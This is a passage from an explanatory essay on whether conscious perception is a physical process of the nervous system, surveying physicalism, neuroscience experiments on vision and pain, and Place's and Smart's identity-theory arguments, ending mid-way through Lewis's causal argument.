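# Consciousness and perception as physical processes of the nervous system

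## What it means to call perception a physical process

Perception is the process by which people and other animals take in their surroundings through the senses. Much of it is conscious. Someone who looks at a red light experiences red as well as reacting to it. Almost everyone agrees that the experience depends on the brain. People disagree about the stronger claim that the experience is itself a physical process in the nervous system, as digestion is a physical process in the gut. Philosophers have argued over versions of that claim since the seventeenth century, and scientists have long thought it partly theirs to settle. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, quote a 1902 article in which a scientist named Minot wanted to treat consciousness "as a strictly biological problem". They also cite a recent review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness.

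Some of that variety reflects disagreement about evidence, and some arises because the phrase "physical process" covers several claims of very different strength. One ordinary act of seeing is enough to show how they differ.

### Seeing a red light

A driver approaching a traffic signal sees that it is red, says "red" and brakes. The *stimulus* is the light that travels from the lamp to the eye. The *neural events* are the electrical and chemical changes that this light sets off in the eye and then in the brain. The *percept* is what the driver consciously perceives, a red disc some way ahead. The *report* is the spoken word, the braking, or anything else from which someone else could work out what the driver saw.

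Percepts do not simply copy stimuli. Someone who stares at a bright lamp and then looks at a blank wall may see an after-image, a coloured patch that is not on the wall. *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), by the philosopher U. T. Place, points out that a person with a green after-image has nothing green in front of them or in their brain. A percept can also change while the stimuli stay fixed. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, most people see first one and then the other. *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, also distinguishes stimulus from percept, using lightning as an example. By "lightning" Smart meant the flash that anyone can observe. He held that how the flash looks to an observer is a state of the observer's brain, caused by the flash.

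Reports matter because nobody can inspect another person's percept. Researchers infer it from behaviour and give most weight to what subjects report of their own experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018). The inference can fail, since the driver could lie about seeing the light, or see it and say nothing.

A neuron is a cell that transmits information to other nerve cells, muscles or glands (BrainFacts, *The Neuron*, 2012). Its branching input fibres, the dendrites, collect signals from thousands of other neurons, and a single long output fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away (Hove and Martinez, *Neurons*). That signal, called a spike or action potential, is an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. Whether a neuron fires a spike depends on the sum of its inputs (Woodruff, *What is a neuron?*).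 When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it causes the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, into the synapse, the contact point with the next cell. The human brain has somewhere between 61 and 99 billion neurons. The usual figure is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify it.

Much of the activity that neuroscientists connect with conscious seeing occurs in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Visual signals enter the cortex mainly through V1, an area at the back of the brain. A V1 neuron spikes when a suitable stimulus appears in one small region of the scene, and usually does not respond to stimuli elsewhere, so its spikes carry information about the scene. Neuroscientists tend to measure how often a neuron spikes or how whole populations of neurons behave, and they have not settled which of these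 electrical properties will best explain consciousness.

The standard description of experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. A state is *phenomenally conscious* when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what the experience resembles. Nagel chose bats because nobody doubts that they have experience, but nobody can say what it is like. The philosopher Ned Block later separated phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The driver's percept is conscious in both senses. Reports directly reveal only access, so every experiment on phenomenal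 consciousness depends on some assumption about how the two are related.

### Accompanying, causing, realising and being

Suppose neuroscientists find a pattern of activity, N, in the driver's cortex that occurs whenever the driver sees red and at no other time. They might then make any of four claims about it.

The weakest claim is that a neural process N *accompanies* the percept. Two things can occur together without either affecting the other, as when two accurate clocks strike the hour at the same time. A percept's usual causes, its usual effects, and background conditions such as the brain's oxygen supply all accompany it, but they reveal little about it.

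A stronger claim is that N *causes* the percept. Place's example of a causal relation is the moon and the tides. Because the moon acts on the tides, the two vary together but are separate things, so a record of tide levels is not a record of the moon. If N causes the percept in this way, the percept is a separate event from N, and we still need to say what kind of event it is.

N might instead *realise* the percept. An alarm clock is anything that makes a noise at a time set in advance. A spring and gears do that job in one clock and a chip does it in another, but in neither case do the works produce the alarm clock as a second object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Physicalism* (2001) gives the philosopher Andrew Melnyk's definition, on which property F realises property G when G is the property of having some property that plays a certain causal role, and F plays that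 role. On this reading, seeing red is a role that N fills in human beings and that something else could fill in an octopus.

The strongest claim is that N *is* the percept. Lightning, similarly, is an electrical discharge in the atmosphere, not something that accompanies the discharge or is produced by it. People knew it by sight long before physicists could describe it. Smart meant "is" strictly, as in "7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5". "You cannot correlate something with itself," he wrote; a detective correlates footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself. If seeing red is N, then a creature that lacks N does not see red, however well it sorts tomatoes from lettuces. Realisation avoids this consequence.

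Experiments that interfere with the brain can more easily rule out that a neural process N merely accompanies a percept than establish whether N is a necessary cause of the percept, realises it or is identical to it. If a lesion abolishes N and the percept disappears too, the result is consistent with all three. The term "neural correlate" is slightly misleading here, because Koch, Massimini and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, define such correlates as the minimum neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. That definition still leaves open whether the mechanisms cause the percept or are the percept. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, treats the search for correlates and the question of whether consciousness reduces to them as separate inquiries.

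### What physicalism rules out

Physicalism is the thesis that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. It concerns what things are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on physicalism notes that a physicalist need not expect neuroscience or physics to replace psychology. A physicalist also need not think that "the driver sees red" means the same as any sentence about neurons. Some philosophers of the 1930s are usually read as holding that view, but hardly anyone defends it now.

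The philosopher David Lewis illustrated "wholly fixed" with a dot-matrix image. Such an image can be symmetrical or cluttered, yet it consists only of dots and gaps, and two images cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. It provides a test for physicalism, which is true of a world only if every possible world that duplicates it physically also duplicates it in all other respects.

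If physicalism is true, then in any world that matches this one particle for particle, with the same signal, retina, spikes and braking, the driver also sees red. No physically identical driver could see green or have no conscious experience of the signal. By contrast, someone who thinks percepts accompany neural events only because of an extra law of nature, one that might have been otherwise, has to accept that such a driver is possible.

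The test is a necessary condition and probably not a sufficient one. The set whose only member is Socrates exists in every possible world where Socrates does, though a set is very different from a man. Similarly, a dualist (someone who holds that the mental is distinct from the physical) could say that experience is non-physical and that the physical facts make it absolutely necessary. This view passes the test, but most philosophers would not call it physicalism. One repair is to say that perception is *grounded* in physical facts, meaning that the driver sees red *in virtue of* them, much as an apple is red in virtue of being a particular shade of red. Critics complain that "grounding" only names the relation they wanted explained. They have a point, but the notion still separates physicalism from this kind of dualism, because anyone who calls perception physically grounded denies that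 something non-physical must be added to the physical facts before there is a percept.

Calling perception a physical process leaves open which facts are relevant. They might concern spikes, the chemistry of living cells, or an abstract organisation that other materials could share. The claim also does not guarantee an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Mind-Body Problem* states that even if mental things are physical things, it does not follow that anyone can explain the mind in terms of biology or physics.

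The philosopher Carl Hempel posed a dilemma about how to define "physical." If it means whatever today's physics covers, physicalism is almost certainly false, since nobody thinks today's physics is complete. If it means whatever an ideal future physics covers, physicalism is nearly empty, since that physics might include minds among its basic entities. One way around this is to define the word by reference to objects instead of theories, counting as physical the kinds of properties that rocks, planets and their constituents have.

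### Computation and formal description

A computation is a rule-governed change of states. The traffic signal contains a simple one. Its controller has three states, red, green and amber, and one input, the tick of a timer. The rule is that at each tick red gives way to green, green to amber and amber to red. In general the rule is a function *f* with

next state = *f*(current state, input).

Nothing in the rule mentions materials, so electrical relays and a microchip can both follow it.

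The three-line table that states this rule is a *formal description*, meaning a description in equations, logical rules or a program that specifies some features of a thing and omits the rest. The table specifies the order of the colours but omits the brightness of the lamps and the heat of the relays. Many more things seem to have a formal description than to compute. An equation describes a falling stone, for example, but few people would say that the stone calculates its fall.

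With these terms we can separate two questions that discussions of the brain often merge, whether perception is physical and whether its physics can be written down without loss. A lossless description fixes every physical feature, so two processes that differ in any way get different descriptions.

Place's favourite example of an identity, the cloud, shows how something can be wholly physical even though no language can describe all its possible states exactly. A cloud is a mass of droplets in suspension and nothing else. Suppose that a single droplet's height above the ground can be any point on a continuous line. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many texts of each length, so all possible finite texts can go into one endless list, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line cannot go into any such list. There are therefore more heights than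 texts, and no language can give every possible cloud its own exact description, although the laws that the droplets obey might fit on a page.

The argument assumes that a droplet has a height to infinitely many decimal places, which may well be false. If it is, the continuous line belongs to the physicist's equations and not to the cloud. The example still shows that a thing could be entirely physical even if no finite text fully described it, and a physicalist need not deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on physicalism mentions in passing that a full statement of the world's physical nature might not be expressible in any language people can understand. Conversely, a dualist could consistently accept that the brain's physics has a perfect description and hold that experience is something else.

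Whether perception is physical and whether mathematics can describe it become much more closely related questions under one definition of "physical". Bertrand Russell thought in 1927 that physical theory deals only in logical and mathematical structure. If "physical" means "what such a theory can state", then a physical feature that resists formal statement is nearly a contradiction in terms. If the word is instead defined by examples such as rocks and planets, such a feature remains possible. Some disagreements about whether mathematics can capture the brain are partly disagreements about which definition to use.

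### Four positions

Most of the debate about conscious perception takes place among four positions, each of which comes in many versions.

The *identity theory*, defended by Place and Smart, is the view that a kind of experience is the same thing as a kind of brain process, just as lightning is a kind of electrical discharge. *Computational functionalism* is the view that any system that carries out the right computation has a mental state, whatever it is made of. *Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. On a fourth view, a complete physical description of someone seeing red would leave out what seeing red is like. Some who hold this view conclude that physicalism is false, and others conclude only that nobody yet understands how it could be true.

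## What experiments show about perception's dependence on the nervous system

All four positions have to fit the same experimental results. In some experiments, researchers recorded neural activity while a subject's percept changed. In others, they altered the activity and asked what the subject perceived.

### From light to spikes

Light from the traffic signal lands on the driver's retina, a thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells are the rods, which work in dim light, and the cones, which need brighter light and make colour vision possible. A human rod holds roughly a hundred million molecules of the pigment rhodopsin. When one absorbs a photon, the smallest unit of light, part of the molecule changes shape. This starts a chain of chemical reactions that closes channels in the rod's outer membrane. In the dark, a steady electric current flows through these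 channels, so when some close, the voltage across the membrane changes and the rod releases less neurotransmitter. A single absorbed photon cuts the current by 2 to 5% at the peak of the response, according to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors to signal single photons* (Pugh, 2018).

Voltage changes in the rods and cones, which do not fire spikes, pass through other retinal cells to the ganglion cells. Ganglion cells do fire spikes, and their axons make up the optic nerve. Most of those axons end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain whose neurons send axons to V1. Signals then spread from V1 to areas with more specialised responses. Most neurons in area MT respond best to motion in one direction. In the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain near the temples, many neurons respond to faces or objects. Other areas use these signals to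 produce movements, such as braking.

The first step of this route is noisy. Rhodopsin sometimes changes shape without absorbing any light, and the rod's response is then indistinguishable from its response to a photon. Pugh gives the rate in primates as 0.006 events per rod per second, or about one every three minutes. At that rate, a patch of 500 rods produces about three false signals a second in complete darkness.

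### How little light a person can see

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the least light that people can see. They kept observers in the dark until their eyes had adapted, showed them faint, brief blue-green flashes, and asked after each flash whether they had seen it. Observers saw a flash 60% of the time when between 54 and 148 photons reached the front of the eye. The eye reflects or absorbs most of these before they get to a rod. Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* gives the number that the rods absorbed as 5 to 14 at most, spread over about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4%, so a rod must be able to signal a single photon. Biologists first recorded such signals directly, in toad rods, in the 1970s.

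Hecht and his colleagues also had a way to estimate the number of photons that did not depend on knowing how much light the eye loses. The number absorbed varies by chance from flash to flash, even when the flashes are nominally identical. If the average is *a*, and an observer sees the flash whenever the rods absorb at least *n* photons, the probability of seeing it is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*a*) (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*n*−1)/(*n*−1)!).

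If an observer must absorb at least *n* = 6 photons to see a flash, for example, a flash that averages six absorbed photons is visible about 55% of the time. The larger *n* is, the more steeply the probability of seeing, *P*, rises with brightness on a logarithmic scale, so the shape of an observer's curve indicates *n*. The measured curves suggested a threshold of five to seven photons. On this account, whether an observer saw a given flash depended almost entirely on how many photons the rods happened to absorb. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* describes this point as less widely appreciated than the threshold.

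Later work weakened that conclusion. Detection also depends on noise in the retina and on how sure observers want to be before they report a flash. Pugh reports that when experimenters encouraged less cautious answers, people reliably detected flashes at least three times weaker than those of 1942.

In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested whether people can detect a single photon. Ordinary lamps and lasers cannot reliably deliver exactly one, because the number in each pulse fluctuates, so the researchers used a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into a pair. One member of the pair went to a camera and the other to the subject's eye, so when the camera detected a single photon, the researchers knew that a single photon had been sent toward the eye. Three men in their twenties sat in a dark chamber and heard two tones 0.8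 seconds apart, one of which marked the moment when a photon could have arrived. They chose which tone they thought it was and rated their confidence.

Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 involved exactly one photon. The men chose correctly on 51.6% of these, where guessing gives 50% (*P* = 0.0545), and on 60% of those in which they gave the highest confidence rating (*P* = 0.001). Only about 6% of the photons should have triggered a rod, so even someone who noticed every triggered rod and guessed the rest of the time would score only 53% (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5). But the standard error was one percentage point, and no subject's results were statistically significant alone. A review, *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, cites another experiment with a single-photon source in which people detected hardly any of the rods' responses to single photons. There is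 much stronger evidence that people can see a handful of photons than that they can see one.

### A colour outside the normal range

Most people have three types of cone, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their sensitivities overlap so much that any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* by stimulating individual cells. They identified the type of each of one or two thousand cones in a small patch of each subject's retina, tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared light, and fired about 100,000 laser pulses a second at selected cones.

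When the researchers aimed light only at M cones, subjects saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural colour, which they named "olo". To check that olo lay outside the normal range, the researchers asked subjects to match it against laser light of a single wavelength, which is as saturated as natural colours get. Every subject had to add white light to olo before the two looked the same. Five subjects made 222 matches across all the colours in the study.

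The control condition used the same laser but shifted each pulse two cones away, and subjects then saw the laser's ordinary colour. In a related task, they reported the orientation of a red line on an olo background reliably when the pulses hit the intended cones, but no better than chance when the pulses were displaced. So the perceived colour depends on which cells respond, and the wavelength matters only through its effect on them. The method is still crude. Fong and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the light the cones captured went to neighbours of the intended cell, so the olo their subjects saw only approximates pure M-cone vision.

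### Neurons that follow the percept

The retina can respond to something that a person or animal does not see. To find neurons whose activity changes with what is seen, researchers mostly use binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and perception alternates between the two. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to report which picture they saw, and recorded from single neurons as the reports changed.

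Some neurons kept responding to a picture that the monkey reported not seeing, while others changed their firing with the report. The proportion that changed was about one in five in V1 and its neighbour V2, around two in five in the intermediate areas V4 and MT, and about nine in ten in the inferotemporal cortex. *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, by Leopold and Logothetis, covers the early areas. According to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, recordings have not revealed any neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus that change their firing with the report. Brain scans, which measure blood flow, do show changes there that go with the percept, so what counts as a neural correlate depends partly on the measuring instrument.

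These monkeys had learned to report what they saw, so some of the activity might reflect the reporting. *A new no-report paradigm* describes a way to avoid this problem. Each eye's picture carried a small spot that jumped about, and the subject followed whichever spot was visible. In six people who also reported what they saw by pressing buttons, the eye movements identified the percept correctly 93% of the time on average. The experimenters then recorded from face-selective regions of the inferotemporal cortex in two monkeys that had never learned to report anything. The cells there carried information about both the picture the monkey was seeing and the suppressed one. So even in the inferotemporal cortex, activity that carries information about a face is not enough for seeing the face.

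Human recordings are rarer because they depend on patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* reports recordings from 78 visually responsive neurons while patients viewed a face with one eye and a place with the other. In three of the five electrode arrays, a program could predict from the spikes which picture the patient would report seeing, about 1.5 seconds before the button press. It is unclear how much of that interval came before the new percept and how much was the time the patient took to notice the change and press the button.

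### Stimulating the cortex

Recordings alone cannot show whether a neuron contributes to a percept or merely varies along with it. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990). Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of the shared motion. MT neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current through a fine electrode excites mostly neurons with one preference. At about half of the sites tested, the current shifted the monkeys' judgements, nearly always towards the direction the neurons there preferred.

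The monkeys might have seen different motion, or seen the same motion and judged it differently. People can describe what they see, so their testimony is more useful on this point. According to Scientific American, Robert Bartholow first stimulated the brain of a conscious patient in 1874, causing her pain and probably hastening her death, and the surgeon Wilder Penfield later used electrical stimulation to map the cortex before operations. In the 1960s the physiologists Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin implanted 80 electrodes over the visual cortex of a blind woman. Stimulation through a single electrode commonly made her see a small spot of white light at a fixed place in her visual field, though no light caused it.

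Stimulating the brain can also change how a person sees a real object. In 2012 the neurologist Josef Parvizi and his colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites on the underside of the brain in a man undergoing tests for epilepsy. He said that the face of the doctor in front of him changed into someone else's while everything else looked the same. He noticed no such change when the doctors only pretended to stimulate those sites. The study included only one patient.

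These results do not show that the stimulated patch alone is enough to produce the percept. Current spreads to nearby axons, and the stimulated neurons excite others elsewhere. The woman who saw spots of light was awake and the rest of her brain was working, and the experiment does not show how much of that was necessary.

### Pain and the brainstem

Surgeons have evoked sensations of light, sound and touch by stimulating the cortex, but hardly ever pain. *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (Devor, 2007) points out that painful stimuli activate areas of the cortex, yet neither stimulating those areas nor widespread epileptic activity produces pain. *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (Devor and colleagues, 2022) adds that epileptic patients rarely feel pain as a seizure begins. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (Baron, Minert and Devor, 2025) extends these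 findings to consciousness in general, suggesting that "raw consciousness emerged with pain" and that the cortex only later began to feed it more complex information.

In a 2026 paper in *The Neuroscientist*, described in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026), Devor and a co-author propose that raw sentience, the feeling of being a conscious observer at all, is located in a structure in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. They cite a 2001 experiment in which Devor and a colleague injected tiny amounts of anaesthetic into one part of rats' brainstems, and the rats temporarily lost consciousness and their response to pain. They also cite a patient who still felt pain despite extensive damage to the cortical areas usually thought to process it, and a 2007 review arguing that children born without a cerebral cortex show signs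 of consciousness.

Electrical stimulation of the cortex sometimes causes pain. In *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole*, 13 of 50 patients felt pain, mostly in the head and face, when doctors stimulated the front tip of the temporal lobe. The facial pain was always on the same side as the electrode, whereas each half of the cortex mainly represents the opposite side of the body. The current may therefore have caused the pain by reaching pain nerves in the membranes around the brain, rather than by acting on the cortex.

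The observation about pain is more secure than the conclusion. An electrode excites many neurons at once in a pattern that doesn't normally occur, and pain may require a pattern that an electrode cannot produce. The rat experiment shows that a part of the brainstem is necessary for consciousness, but that doesn't show that consciousness arises there, since the heart is necessary too. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, most researchers think that the upper brainstem enables conscious experience without being its immediate correlate, but current evidence does not rule out the brainstem hypothesis. The 2026 paper uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean the feeling of being an observer, and classes particular sights and sounds under access. In the previous section's usage, seeing red is itself a phenomenally conscious state. So even if Devor is right about where the feeling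 of being an observer comes from, that doesn't settle where the experience of red comes from.

### A test of two theories

Neuroscientists disagree about vision as well as pain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an ambitious attempt to settle where and when conscious vision occurs, which did not confirm either of the theories it tested. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

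*Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that a person becomes conscious of something when information about it spreads through a network of distant brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Its supporters expected a short burst of activity, or "ignition", in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In between, the information could persist without sustained activity. *Integrated information theory* equates consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters located the relevant network in the back of the cortex and expected activity and synchrony there to last as long as the experience.

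The 256 participants viewed clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 participants for changes in blood flow in the brain, measured the magnetic fields of brain activity in 102, and recorded from electrodes already inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. Participants had to spot particular targets, which let the team distinguish pictures relevant to the task from those participants only saw.

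Both theories predicted that the relevant part of the brain would hold information about what the person saw. Using electrode recordings, a program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. The program could also tell which way a face was pointing from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones. Magnetic recordings gave only a faint prefrontal signal of the face's direction, which may have leaked from elsewhere. The participants plainly saw which way the faces pointed, so if everything a person is conscious of spreads through the prefrontal cortex, that information should have been there.

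Integrated information theory narrowly met the timing criterion that its supporters had accepted. Activity lasted as long as the picture at 25 of 657 electrodes in the back of the cortex, and at only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about the direction of a face faded within half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. Workspace theory did worse, because in the main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted burst at both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

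The last prediction concerned communication between areas. Integrated information theory required lasting synchrony between early visual areas and the areas selective for faces and objects, but the team found only brief synchrony. This is the most direct challenge to the theory, although only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas. Workspace theory predicted a link between visual areas and prefrontal cortex. The team did not find this link with the measure chosen in advance, but did find it with a different measure they tried afterwards.

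Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They tested only the biological claims that supporters attach to each theory, not its mathematical or computational core. A supporter could keep the core and propose a different location in the brain for it, so evidence against one location, however strong, would not necessarily refute a computational theory of consciousness.

Tests of this kind are unusual. A literature survey cited in *Consciousness science* found that only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory, and only 7% tested more than one theory at a time. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* suggests that the more important lesson of the 2025 results is about the measurements, not the theories. Recordings from single neurons would help, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol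 for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who both worked on the 2025 test, instead blame a shared assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream, which they question in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). If it is not continuous, looking for neural activity that lasts as long as the picture may be a mistake.

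Researchers do not know whether the events that matter for seeing a face occur at the front or the back of the cortex, whether they are brief or sustained, or whether the rate of firing matters more than its synchrony. Someone who says that seeing red is a neural process cannot yet say which process it is.

### What interventions can and cannot prove

The experiments establish a very specific dependence. Shifting laser pulses by two cones changes the colour a person sees, and a current at a face-selective site changes how faces look and nothing else. The brain therefore does more than supply general conditions for perception, which is the heart's role. The spots of light in the blind woman's visual field show that events inside the nervous system can produce an experience of light without its usual stimulus or any outside object, whatever role objects play in ordinary seeing.

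These results do not settle whether seeing red is the neural process N or a separate event that a law of nature ties to N. Both views predict that the subject sees red when an experimenter produces N, and stops seeing it when the experimenter blocks N. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(result, if identity) / P(result, if lawful link).

For every experiment in this section, the two probabilities are equal or nearly equal, so the fraction is 1 or close to it. More experiments of the same sort would make N more precise but would not change the odds. Place and Smart argued for identity mainly on the ground that it is the simpler explanation, and did not claim that such experiments would change the odds.

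Evidence about timing could also change the odds. If seeing red is N, it starts exactly when N starts, whereas a percept that N causes could begin slightly later. A reliable delay would therefore count against identity. But experimenters can time a percept only through reports, which lag behind the percept by a variable amount, as with the button presses in the human rivalry experiment.

Researchers might also find that two very different neural processes produce exactly the same percept, such as red. Seeing red could not then be identical to either process, but a law could still link it to both. An identity theorist could reply that the two processes belong to a single broader kind, but the strength of that reply would depend on how well the theorist could describe that kind.

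The most decisive evidence that a percept is something more than neural activity would be neurons that fire without sufficient physical cause. If a separate percept acted on the brain, there should be such neurons among those that lead a person who sees red to say "red". Nobody has found any, but nobody has traced every cause of a spoken word through a human brain either. If percepts are separate from neural activity but have no effects, no such neurons would exist, and every recording would be the same as if percepts were neural activity.

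## The identity view: a perception is a brain process

Experiments on the brain are equally consistent with perceptions being brain processes and with the two merely being linked by laws, so philosophers who think that seeing red *is* a neural process have had to argue for it on other grounds. Most of their arguments date from a dozen years in the mid-twentieth century. The Austrian-American philosopher Herbert Feigl published a long essay, *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), between the papers of Place and his colleague Smart, and Smart regarded it as a defence of much the same thesis. David Lewis, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, in 1968, added a causal argument.

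Place restricted the claim to experiences, such as sensations, mental images, and the way things look and sound. He thought knowing or wanting something was a disposition to behave in certain ways.

### Identities that people had to discover

Lightning is an electrical discharge, but nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "lightning". To show how such an identity can hold, Place compared two uses of "is". A square is an equilateral rectangle by definition, but a visitor can learn that a man's table is an old packing case only by looking. We can sensibly add "and nothing else" to both sentences, but not to "her hat is red". So the sentence about the table tells us what the table is, although "table" and "packing case" mean different things.

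Critics argued that pain could not be a brain process because a person could say without contradiction that someone was in pain while nothing was going on in their brain. Place answered that a person could also say without contradiction that a man owned a table but no packing case, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no table could be a packing case.

He thought the mistake was tempting because the reasoning usually works. If every table in the world were a packing case, the word "table" would soon come to imply "packing case". Words don't become linked this way when people cannot make the two observations together. A cloud looks fleecy from a distance, but someone inside it sees droplets and calls it fog. Observations of experience and brain activity are even more separate, because introspection never reveals impulses crossing synapses, just as looking harder at lightning never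 reveals electric charges.

Place holds that two sets of observations are of the same event if the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, directly explain the everyday ones. Charges moving through the air produce the light that leads a bystander to report a flash of lightning. The moon, by contrast, explains a tide gauge reading only indirectly, through its effect on the tide. To identify seeing red with a neural process N, researchers would have to show that N explains what people report when they see red. This test cannot exclude every rival view, because a dualist who thinks that experiences have no effects also expects brain processes to explain every report.

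Smart faced a related objection, that an illiterate peasant can talk about aches and after-images while knowing nothing about brains. He replied that a nation of late risers who had never seen the Morning Star could still use the name "Evening Star" for the same planet that others call the Morning Star.

The philosopher Max Black suggested a harder objection. People can use two names for one planet because it has two features, its appearance in the evening and its appearance in the morning. If "seeing orange" and "process N" are two descriptions of one event, the event presumably has a feature through which people recognise it as seeing orange, and that feature does not seem physical. Smart answered that someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on which is like what goes on when they really see an orange. This description is *topic-neutral*, meaning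 that it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly say "someone is in the room" when a doctor is there.

Smart's answer works only if people can notice that two experiences are alike without knowing in what respect, and he was not sure that they can. Recognising a voice on the telephone seems to be an example, since few people can say what distinguishes a friend's voice. But many philosophers think that a person who sees orange knows more about the experience than its resemblance to another one.

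### Nothing green in the head

The physiologist Charles Sherrington could follow the sun's light from the eye to the cortex as an ordinary chain of causes, but he could not see how the next step, in which a person sees a bright disc in the sky, belonged to the same chain. He concluded that there were two series of events, one physical and one mental. Place traced this conclusion to what he called the *phenomenological fallacy*, the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. The green after-image shows how the fallacy works:

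1. A person truthfully reports a green after-image.
2. So there is something green that the person is aware of.
3. Nothing in front of the person or in their brain is green.
4. So the green thing is not physical.

Place argued that a report of a green after-image can be true when nothing green is present. Children learn the word "green" from objects around them, and only later learn to describe their experiences, by mentioning the objects that normally cause them. Someone who reports a green after-image is therefore saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. Similarly, to explain why a stationary light seems to move, a physiologist only needs to find the kind of brain process that normally occurs when the person watches a moving object, not anything moving in the brain. Smart added that the identity theory is about the experience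 of having an after-image, and that after-images themselves, strictly speaking, do not exist.

The laser-evoked colour "olo" poses a difficulty for Place's account because no object normally causes it. People can describe it as like the colour of blue-green objects, which fits his account, but "more saturated than any of them" seems to describe the experience itself rather than its usual cause.

If Place is right, physicalists do not have to explain how there could be green objects in the head. But someone can accept this and still ask why having the after-image feels the way it does, or feels like anything.

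### The argument from simplicity

Smart's main positive argument runs as follows:

1. Each kind of experience goes with a kind of brain process.
2. All possible observations fit equally well whether the experience is the brain process or a separate thing that the process produces and that has no effects of its own.
3. If experiences are separate, nature needs extra basic laws to attach them to brain processes.
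4. Between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer unexplained laws and entities.
5. So we should believe that experiences are brain processes.

Smart called experiences of this separate kind "nomological danglers", a name he borrowed from Feigl, because they would hang from the physical world by laws ("nomological" means "to do with laws") and do nothing else. He found such laws hard to believe because the basic laws known to science relate simple things such as particles, while these would relate simple ingredients to arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons. He compared the dualist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God made the earth about 4000 BC with fossils and eroded cliffs already in place. No observation could refute Gosse, but if he were right, nobody could explain why pterodactyl bones have the shape they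 do.

The comparison is slightly unfair. Geologists reject Gosse because they can explain the fossils, but an identity theorist who says that seeing red is N has not explained why N is the experience of red rather than green. David Papineau, a philosopher who defends physicalism, replies in *The Problem of Consciousness* (2020) that identities need no explanation. We can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, but not why he was the same man as Mark Twain.

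That reply is good if the identity holds, so it cannot be a reason to believe the identity. Smart recognised that simplicity can decide between the two views only if nothing else does. He preferred the identity view only if there was no convincing philosophical argument for dualism, and he called his opening case "largely a confession of faith".

### The argument from causal role

Lewis wanted something stronger than a preference. He argued that anyone who thinks physics can explain all physical events must accept the identity theory:

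1. By definition, an experience is the state with certain typical causes and effects.
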